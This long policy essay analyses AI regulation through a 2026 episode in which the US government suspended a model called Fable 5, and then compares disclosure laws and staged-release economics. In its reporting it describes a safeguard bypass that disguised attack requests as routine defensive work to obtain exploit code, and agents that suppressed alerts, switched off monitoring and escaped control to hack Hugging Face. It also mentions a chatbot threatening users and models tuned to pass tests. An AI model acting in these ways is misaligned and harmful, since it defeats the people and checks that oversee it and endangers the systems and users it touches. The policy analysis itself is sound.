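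These conditions would tend to reverse Friedman's bias, but not in every case. Investigators might trace a very large disaster to one model, and the official who had cleared it would then face more anger than any delay could cause. Officials are also blamed much more if they ignored a specific warning than if they had none. The American officials who dealt with Fable 5 received a specific warning two days after its release.

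### How the government took Fable 5 off the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, without the safeguards against hacking, to a small group of vetted organisations so that they could repair important systems. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's launch post said that the classifiers passed on requests in fewer than 5% of sessions and that the company had deliberately set them to catch some harmless requests.

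The US government, UK AISI and several private organisations had tested the safeguards. In a programme that paid outsiders to find faults, more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak (a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities). UK AISI had made progress towards one in a short initial test. If every hour of testing is equally informative, then by the 3/*n* rule, 1,000 hours without a success mean the rate could still be as high as one success in about every 330 hours. At that rate, a thousand people trying for an hour each after release might find three.

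Amazon's researchers found a narrower way past the safeguards within days. On Thursday 11 June the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about it. Nolan's sources said the subject came up by chance during a White House call about something else, and that Jassy was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's leading models. But a person quoted by Politico said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells access to competing models, so it stands to gain from both Anthropic's success and its competitors'.

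On Friday, Bessent and other officials held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A senior White House official told Politico that officials had begged the company for hours to cooperate. A person familiar with Anthropic's position denied this and said the White House had given the company 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. The Commerce Department's order barring foreign nationals reached the company at 5:21 pm. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

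Officials explained their reasons mostly through anonymous remarks to reporters. One told Politico that the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings and saw enough evidence of a serious vulnerability. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the same method, but did not give the basis for it. Anthropic said that officials had never raised this suspicion with the company, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*.

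Other officials complained about Anthropic's conduct, and one blamed its "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerability (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). The quarrel had begun earlier, after Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos and officials later learned that about 50 more already had it. They suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust* reports that the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA had already pushed for export controls by then. A person close to Anthropic said the company had not withheld the firm's name and had quickly cut off its access.

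These complaints justify different measures. If the government was worried about who had Mythos, it could have restricted Mythos 5 alone. Only the bypass was a reason to withdraw Fable 5, so the case depends largely on what the bypass could do.

### What the bypass made possible

Broadly, the method presented a request as routine defensive work when the classifiers should have stopped it. Fable 5 then identified several software weaknesses and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Defenders need such code to check that a repair has worked, and attackers can use it as a starting point.

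Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses when the company gave them the same tasks. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the demonstration, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are correct, taking Fable 5 away deprived attackers of very little, since they could have used another model.

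Anthropic had a large financial stake in this conclusion, and its comparison covered only the tasks in Amazon's report. When a strong model and a weak one both solve an easy problem, the result is little evidence of how far the strong one would get on a hard problem. Anthropic says the method gave no access to the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, but it has not described trying the method on well-defended software.

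Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read Amazon's paper and thought she was the only outside expert who had. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used publicly known weaknesses and others they had planted themselves, and that they needed several manual steps to get their result. She calls the order misguided and says that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. Kahn (2026) reported that she found the bypass easy to carry out but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Her opinion carries weight because she saw the evidence, although Anthropic chose to show it to her.

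Nearly 150 security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that they called models of this class "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting weaknesses. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the letter and had talked to technical staff involved in the dispute. But Moussouris acknowledged that colleagues who signed had not yet read Amazon's paper. The letter is good evidence of how defenders use such models, but it is weaker evidence of what Amazon had found.

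CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension. Anthropic says the centre's researchers agree that both sets are extraordinarily strong. This need not contradict what the White House official said about the NSA, since strong safeguards can still have one serious gap. However, the public learned of each judgement from a party to the dispute.

### The price of the new filter

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Even before the change, users had complained that the safeguards were too strict, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

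Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests the filter stops, but even a small increase could matter. For illustration, suppose that one programming request in 10,000 is malicious and that the new filter wrongly flags an extra 1% of the harmless ones. In a million requests, it would catch 99 of the 100 malicious ones and flag another 10,000 or so harmless ones, roughly 100 for each malicious request caught.

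A flagged request goes to Opus 4.8, so the user usually gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal. This limits the harm to honest users, but it may also limit the filter's benefit, because Anthropic says Opus 4.8 could find the same weaknesses. If the company is right, the filter sends suspicious requests to a model that can do much the same thing, and honest users get weaker answers for very little extra safety. The filter is much more useful if the government was right that the bypass could reach abilities only Fable 5 had.

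### Mistaken refusal or corrected approval

Most public evidence suggests that the suspension was a mistaken refusal. The outside expert who read Amazon's paper thought it described ordinary defensive work, and the government left models with similar abilities on the market. The government also cut off the vetted defenders who used Mythos 5. That product came without Fable 5's safeguards, so a way around them gave no new reason to worry about it.

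On the opposite reading, the mistake was letting the model launch on 9 June. The government had helped to test the safeguards and, according to AI Central, raised no objection to the launch. Within days, researchers at one company got past the safeguards, and officials could not know how widely the method would work or who else had found it. They acted the day after they heard, and the model came back with a stronger filter. The FAA, by contrast, let the 737 MAX keep flying for the 132 days between its two crashes.

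Choosing confidently between these readings requires knowing what the bypass could have done against difficult targets. A mistaken refusal is more likely based on the public evidence, but much of that evidence came from Anthropic or from someone Anthropic had approached, and the government may have had secret evidence.

Officials could also have been right to act even if they were wrong about the danger. Suppose that a safe model does 1 unit of good, spread evenly over a year, and a dangerous one does 50 units of harm. Halting a safe model for 18 days then loses about 0.05 units of good. If the developer can remove the danger during the halt, stopping a dangerous model prevents 50 units of harm. The halt is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 0.1%, far below the 2% needed to justify a permanent refusal. If the developer doesn't remove the danger, the halt only delays both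 the harm and the benefit, and the threshold returns to 2%.

A short halt is harder to justify as a general rule. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) points out that every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps, so a government that recalled a model over each gap would stop nearly all new releases. Businesses would also hesitate to build on models that could be withdrawn overnight. Michael Semick, who was using Fable 5 to write software for his new company in Seattle, told The Washington Post that losing it would slow him down but not stop him.

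The timing is consistent with fear of blame driving the decision. The government accepted the general risk of releasing Fable 5, then reacted within a day to a specific warning from a well-known executive. Any later attack using the method in that warning would have been easy to connect with the officials who had heard it. But hostility towards Anthropic would also explain the decision. In February the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours closer oversight of AI, asked publicly whether national security was the real motive.

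Friedman's account is a poor fit for what followed. The people who lost access knew what they had lost, and the open letter appeared within two days. If the suspension was a mistake, the government corrected it in 18 days, while mistaken refusals of drugs can last for years. This is partly because people had already used Fable 5. If the government had stopped it before release, Anthropic would still have protested, but few others could have said what they were missing.

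### Refusals without a published standard

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, objects that nobody knows what made Fable 5 too dangerous to sell or what would make such a model safe enough. It argues that EO 14409 was supposed to be voluntary but has in effect created a licensing system. Cato also dislikes the FDA's approach but considers the AI arrangement worse in some respects, because the FDA must decide on technical grounds under a law that Congress can oversee. It wants Congress to write rules that cover only significant risks, with public reasons for decisions and a right of appeal.

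Cato says that companies that avoid the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation, but it overstates its case by citing Fable 5 as proof. Anthropic says it did let the government test the model, so the episode suggests that cooperating did not protect the company. One official did accuse Anthropic of ignoring the testing process set up by the order, but the order was then only ten days old and gave officials 60 days to design part of that process.

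The terms on which the controls ended support Cato's main complaint. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and address them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity. None of these promises defines how resistant to misuse a model has to be, so another developer could not use them to tell whether its own product would pass. The government has not published its testing framework either.

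Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for rating bypasses. The scale would rate a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. Amazon's method would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. Its scores on the two measures of ease are less clear, since Moussouris found the bypass simple but described several manual steps. A government using such a scale would still have to decide which score justifies a recall, and the companies drafting the scale have a stake in that decision.

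Cato also mentions that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. Cato gives no reason for the request, and without one outsiders cannot tell whether the delay prevented harm or held back a safe model. The delay is closer to what Friedman described than the Fable 5 order was, because a request leaves no formal decision to challenge, and people who have not yet used a model are unlikely to organise a letter asking for it.

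## Whether mandatory disclosure reduces mistaken approvals

The government did not explain why it wanted GPT-5.6 delayed, and it gave few details of its case against Fable 5. Developers also withhold much of what they know. The usual remedy is a transparency mandate, a legal duty to disclose safety information. How much it would reduce mistaken approvals depends on why regulators make them.

People who blame mistaken approvals on information asymmetry expect the most from mandatory disclosure. In the worked example, a regulator wrongly approved a system because it did not know that the developer had tuned the model to the test. If the developer had been required to disclose this, the regulator would have refused approval.

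Those who attribute mistaken approvals to ambiguous evidence expect less from mandatory disclosure, because developers cannot disclose what they do not know. Two officials who initially put the probability that a system is dangerous at 1% and 20% could read every file the developer has and still disagree. If the cause is regulatory capture, giving the regulator more information won't help much, although publishing the same documents would make a bad decision harder to defend.

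### Why firms might disclose without a law

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that firms may reveal everything even if no law requires them to. This is the unravelling argument mentioned earlier.

Five developers each know how likely their own model is to be dangerous. The figures are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Each developer can prove its figure or stay silent, but cannot lie. The regulator knows the range of figures but not who has which, and it sets stricter conditions the higher its estimate, so every developer wants a low one. If all five stay silent, the regulator's best estimate for each is the average, 3%. Two of them can do better than that by speaking up, and the average for the rest then gets worse:

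| Developers still silent | Regulator's estimate for each | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% | 3% | 1% and 2% |
| 3%, 4%, 5% | 4% | 3% |
| 4%, 5% | 4.5% | 4% |
| 5% | 5% | Nobody |

In the end only the most dangerous model's developer is silent, and its silence gives it away.

If the regulator cannot check a figure, a developer whose true figure is 5% can claim 1%, so the regulator cannot rely on any developer's claim. Requiring disclosure does not fix this unless the law also punishes false statements and someone can inspect the evidence.

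The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument also fails if a developer might have nothing to disclose. Suppose there are ten developers. Five have tested their models and got the figures above. The other five never ran the test, and their models average 3%. The tested developers at 1%, 2% and 3% still disclose, but those at 4% and 5% now do better by staying silent. The regulator can't tell them from the five untested developers, so it can only assign all seven the average, about 3.4%.

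A law can fix this by requiring every developer to run the test. But a law that only requires developers to disclose results they already have may backfire, as Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite pointed out in 1985. Without such a law, a firm has a reason to test and publish, because people suspect a silent firm of hiding a bad result. Under the law, a firm that reports nothing can plausibly say it never tested, so it may prefer not to test. In the Medicare case, the evidence probably sat unread in OpenAI's logs for most of 54 days. Nothing suggests that OpenAI avoided looking on purpose, but a duty to report only known incidents would give a developer some reason to avoid looking.

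Unravelling also depends on readers noticing when information is missing. Before 1994, nutrition labels on salad dressing were voluntary in the United States. The economist Alan Mathios found that the low-fat dressings carried them and most of the fattier ones did not, which is how unravelling should begin. But the fattiest dressings lost sales once labels became compulsory, which suggests that shoppers had not been treating a missing label as a sign of high fat.

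Officials who review models for a living should be better than shoppers at inferring that a missing result is probably a bad one. But the inference is not enough if they can't act on it, and CAISI cannot hold back a model over a missing result.

### What California now requires

California's SB 53 is the first American law of this kind to take effect, on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk (State of California, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. With each new model, the developers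 must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part.

The most useful new information goes to officials in confidence. SB 53 requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Federal officials received similar information for a time under President Biden's October 2023 order, which required developers of the most powerful models to report safety-test results, even for models still in development. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and until SB 53 took effect, developers had no general duty to tell American officials what they had concluded about the danger of an unreleased model.

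Developers often object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. California's SB 53 lets them redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Reports they send to the state in confidence are exempt from its public records law. Drug companies have long given the FDA manufacturing details that competitors would want, so concern about trade secrets justifies limiting who reads a document but is a poor reason to withhold it from the regulator.

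A more serious weakness is that the information goes to the Office of Emergency Services, which cannot delay or halt a model. The office may forward incident reports to the federal government, but the law does not expressly allow it to forward the summaries about internal use. The public report can also appear on the same day as the model, so officials may have no time to act on it before release.

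Critics of disclosure laws also expect box-ticking, where firms produce documents that satisfy the law but contain no useful information. SB 53 is vulnerable to this because it requires a framework to describe the developer's approach to ten topics, such as how it sets danger thresholds, but does not say where a threshold should lie. The law penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives the documents some force but also gives developers a reason to write them vaguely.

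In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards it had promised in its framework for a model with "High" hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Outsiders could check the release against the framework because OpenAI had published it, but the unclear wording let OpenAI dispute the accusation.

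### Which incidents count

SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The narrow definition covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, harm on the catastrophic scale described above, and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) if somebody is hurt as a result. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

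The Medicare breach hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agent had also deceived the company in that way, and nothing in the released records suggests that it did. The attack on Hugging Face probably falls outside the definition for the same reasons. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That comes closer to meeting the definition, but the developer is the first to judge whether the agents used deception and how much the danger rose.

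In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) complained that developers largely decide for themselves how to disclose incidents and what to tell officials. This was no longer entirely true, because SB 53 was already in force, but it was still nearly true for incidents short of death or disaster.

The public can't yet tell whether any developer has reported an incident under SB 53, because reports are confidential and the state's first anonymized summary is not due until 2027.

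### How New York and the European Union differ

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has produced no evidence yet. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes it as building on California's SB 53, and amendments in early 2026 brought its wording closer to that law's. Its main addition is faster reporting: developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours, so officials could learn of one up to 12 days sooner than in California. The reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can also write rules.

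The EU's AI Act sets a lower computing threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission of the model, test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Because testing is required, a developer cannot comply by staying ignorant of the risks. The developer must also have technical documents ready for the Commission's AI Office on request.

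A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Most leading developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signatories promise to give the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it, with limited room for delay. The report must explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable and when that reasoning would no longer hold. This is much closer to a safety case than anything in the American laws. Previously, a regulator could see that a developer had decided to release a model but had no right to see the reasoning behind the decision.

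| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who receives confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
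| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California and the EU differ more in their penalties than in the duties they impose. OpenAI estimated that searching its old logs would cost over $500,000 a day, so California's maximum fine for one violation equals about two days of that search. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. A firm that considered only money might therefore disclose a damaging result to EU regulators but hide it from California's.

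The European regulator is also the only one of the three that can order a general-purpose model off the market, so it can act on what it learns. The American laws could still lose force, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has already opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

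### What happened when medicine made researchers disclose

The AI laws are too new to show whether disclosure changes anyone's judgement, but medicine has a longer record. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin checked whether the treatment had improved the main outcome in all 55 large heart-disease trials of drugs or dietary supplements that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded since 1970.

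The American public register of clinical trials opened in 2000. Researchers who register a trial state in advance which outcome will decide whether the treatment worked. In a comparison of 55 trials, 17 of the 30 published before 2000 reported a significant benefit (57%). Only two of the 25 published later did (8%), and all 25 were registered.

Researchers' freedom to choose which outcome to emphasize after seeing the results could explain much of the gap. If a useless treatment has a 5% chance of appearing to help on any one measure, it has about a 40% chance of appearing to help on at least one of ten independent measures. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a benefit on some other heart-related measure. Under the earlier practice, some of those might have become the headline result.

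Comparing two periods cannot prove that registration caused the change. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and researchers may have tested the most promising ideas first. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out two other explanations, because the share of trials that used a placebo had not changed and industry co-funding made no difference to the results.

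SB 53 has no equivalent of trial registration. A developer publishes its general method in advance but does not have to list the tests it will run on a particular model. It can therefore run many tests and focus its summary on the favourable results, as long as the summary isn't materially misleading.

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared what the FDA knew about 12 antidepressants with what had been published. They obtained the agency's reviews of 74 trials, involving 12,564 patients, and looked for each trial in the medical journals. The FDA had the results of all 74 because companies had to tell it about the trials before running them.

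| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journals, 94% of the published trials were reported as positive, compared with 51% of the trials in the FDA's files. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did.

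This is good evidence that firms and researchers select what they publish, and that a regulator with a legal right to every result avoids being misled by that selection. It is weaker evidence that the regulator then decides differently. The FDA approved all 12 drugs because its rules require at least two convincing positive trials and set no fixed way to weigh failed trials against them. Those approvals need not have been mistakes, since each drug beat a placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all the trials. But if a regulator required only two favourable results, the developer of an AI model could disclose 20 unfavourable ones and still win approval.

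### What AI developers reveal so far

When disclosure is voluntary, AI developers vary widely in what they publish. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their data, computing power, models and the models' effects. The average score was 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

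Part of the drop occurred because the researchers had changed the index's questions and some of the companies it covered. The index also rewards disclosure of any kind, so a company could score well by fully describing a dangerous model. Still, scores ranging from 14 to 95 are hard to reconcile with unravelling. If customers and officials treated silence as a bad sign, the lowest-scoring companies should have suffered for it and published more. The index appeared in December 2025, a few weeks before SB 53 took effect, so a later edition could show whether the law has raised the lowest scores.

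Companies are especially reluctant to publish accounts of failures. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, so other developers could not learn from the failure.

California's investigation of OpenAI gives a rough idea of how much more a company can disclose when legally required to. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in September 2026 and sued it on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. His complaint alleges that by then OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

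No court has tested these figures, and they do not mean that the agents carried out 80 successful attacks. OpenAI may also have counted differently in public, for example by grouping related events. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit singled it out for something every major laboratory had found.

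*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, the full extent of the problem was still unknown after the subpoena because OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about the incidents. The claims that news outlets reported rest on older laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices. Under the unfair business practices law, Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation he proves. SB 53 allows far larger penalties, but its definition of an incident gives him little basis for claims about incidents.

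### A testing framework that the public cannot read

Regulators also hold information that could prevent mistakes if others saw it. The White House finished its framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but kept the text secret, and would not say who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) gives the group's reasons, including the lack of any published legal basis for the reviews. The first release of documents came within two weeks and ran to 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out, as Marcus (2026) notes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

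In September the US government agreed to a deal with Protect Democracy over a request for records on its framework for reviewing AI models before release, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October it refused to release anything more, citing national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of internal advice. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the refusal letter and its index of records. The framework is seven pages long, and most of the other records are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may have early access to a model.

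There are good reasons to keep part of such a system secret. A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to pass them. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network would also help attackers. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* says the framework's real purpose may be to give the government early knowledge of new hacking tools, which any government would want to keep secret.

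These reasons apply to the test questions and to some of the results. They apply less clearly to the definition of a covered model or the rule for deciding what happens after a test. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* makes this point, and argues for withholding only the details that would help an attacker. Keeping the definition secret may not stop developers from building models that fall just short of it, because the companies with the most to gain from doing so are the most likely to know the definition. The White House discussed the framework with the largest developers in August, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had largely left out open-source developers.

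If the definition of which models must be tested is not published, outsiders can't check it for errors. Suppose 50 of every thousand models are dangerous and the test catches 80% of the dangerous models it is given. If all 50 are tested, 10 are mistakenly approved. If the definition is slightly wrong and leaves out a fifth of them, 10 reach the public untested and the test misses 8 of the other 40, so mistaken approvals rise to 18. An outside researcher or a competitor who could read the definition might notice the gap.

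Testers can just as easily miss errors in their own scoring. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave an example in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). If testers ask an agent to book a flight and check only that the booking is correct, they will not see a serious mistake it made along the way. Publishing the method would let other specialists point this out. American car-safety officials publish their crash-test data, but the government's AI testing centre has stopped publishing its reports. Members of Congress began asking why in August.

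The secrecy also prevents unravelling among developers. CBS News found that neither developers nor the government has to publish a review's results, or even say whether one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process "productive", but that does not reveal what the testers concluded. When another developer stays silent, its customers cannot tell whether its model did badly or was never tested. A public list of the models the government has reviewed would remove that doubt without revealing any test questions.

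## Whether slower release reveals danger in time

If nobody knows whether an AI system is dangerous, a regulator can't find out through disclosure, but it can try to find out by slowing the system's release. It can make the developer wait, or let a small group use the system first, which is called a staged release. Slower release reduces mistaken approvals only if the extra time produces information, or if it limits the harm while information arrives. Otherwise, a one-year delay only postpones the damage from a dangerous system, and the public loses a year of benefit if the system is safe.

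The worked example shows how much depends on the information. As before, a safe system does 1 unit of good over its useful life and a dangerous one does 50 units of harm. The regulator can release the system to everyone at once, refuse it, or run a trial. The trial takes up the first tenth of the system's life and includes 1% of its users. If it exposes a danger, the regulator withdraws the system, and otherwise everyone gets it. The best choice depends on the chance of danger beforehand:

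| Share of dangerous systems the trial exposes | Release at once if the chance of danger is | Run the trial if it is | Refuse if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 2% | Never | Above 2% |
| 20% | Below 0.7% | 0.7% to 2.4% | Above 2.4% |
| 80% | Below 0.24% | 0.24% to 9% | Above 9% |

A trial that exposes no dangers is never the best choice. If a trial exposes most dangers, the regulator can accept systems it would otherwise have to refuse, and the trial is also worth running on many systems it would otherwise have released at once. These results assume that the trial raises no false alarms and that withdrawing the system ends the harm.

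### Dangers that appear with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) asked how fast an economy should adopt a technology such as AI if it might turn out to cause a disaster. In their model, each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The disaster, if there is one, happens at a random time. It damages the sectors using the new technology, and some of them cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that the chatbots harmed learning.

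Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. If *μ* is the initial chance that a disaster is coming and *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, the chance after *t* quiet years is:

*μ*(*t*) = *μe*<sup>−*λt*</sup> / (*μe*<sup>−*λt*</sup> + 1 − *μ*)

A sector should switch once the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss. Let *O* and *N* be its output with the old and new technology, *d* the damage as a multiple of *N*, and *η* the chance that it cannot switch back. With a discount rate *ρ* and growth rates *g*<sub>O</sub> and *g*<sub>N</sub>, the condition is:

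*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>O</sub>) + (*d* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>N</sub>)]

The term in brackets is the old output that a trapped sector permanently loses, plus the amount by which its continuing damage exceeds what the new technology produces.

For an illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. They give each sector an even chance of being trapped, and let the damage range from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows at 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. Their condition then gives roughly these dates:

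| Growth of the new technology | First sectors switch | Half have switched | All have switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 3.8% a year | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

The faster-growing technology should start earlier but take longer to spread. As it becomes more capable, it can do more damage when it goes wrong. Delay also gives up a smaller share of the benefit, because more of the benefit comes later. In the faster case, output 50 years from now counts for about 90% as much as output today, after growth and discounting. People who would have benefited in the next decade might not accept that trade. The result also depends on the damage being severe. If a trapped sector would still produce more than it destroyed, faster growth would be a reason to adopt sooner.

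Acemoglu and Lensman warn that the values to put into the model are hugely uncertain, so the table is not a timetable for AI. The formula for *μ*(*t*) is still useful for showing that a short wait reveals little about dangers that are slow to appear. With their figures, 30 quiet days lower the chance of disaster from 20% to 19.93%, and getting it below the 2% limit in the worked example would take about 50 years. If the danger instead took six months to appear on average, 15 months would be enough.

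In the model, companies left to set their own pace also adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage that companies ignore would correct this. A single tax rate for the whole economy often would not, because the most harmful uses may be among the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of false information on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A regulator that cannot tax each sector separately can still do some good by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, if it knows roughly which sectors those are.

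### Dangers that appear only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that information arrives at the same rate however few people use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) drops that assumption and often gives the opposite advice. In its model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of potential users who have the system, so a regulator learns nothing by waiting while nobody has it.

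Gans divides time into two periods. If both periods matter equally and the weights are those from the worked example, the regulator should release a system to everyone at once when the chance of danger is below about 4%, and refuse it above that. This limit is twice the usual one because the regulator can withdraw the system after the first period if it proves harmful.

Having more users in the first period makes the regulator more likely to discover a danger, but if users cannot give the system up, more of them will be stuck with it. In that case, for a system at the 2% limit, where release and refusal are otherwise equally good, the best policy in Gans's model is to release it to half the users first.

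Gans's case for speed depends heavily on his assumption that 1% of users have only a 1% chance of revealing a danger. A few skilled people trying to break a system may find more faults than a million ordinary users. When they do, a small trial provides most of the information at a fraction of the risk. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* similarly argues for running small experiments instead of pausing, while the damage can still be limited.

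Before an AI model is released, a laboratory can measure whether it can break into a network. It is much harder to learn in a laboratory whether a filter will withstand millions of inventive users, or whether people will come to depend on a chatbot in ways that hurt them. A regulator that delays a system to answer the last two questions will mostly lose time unless it lets some people use the system.

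### Making the trial compulsory

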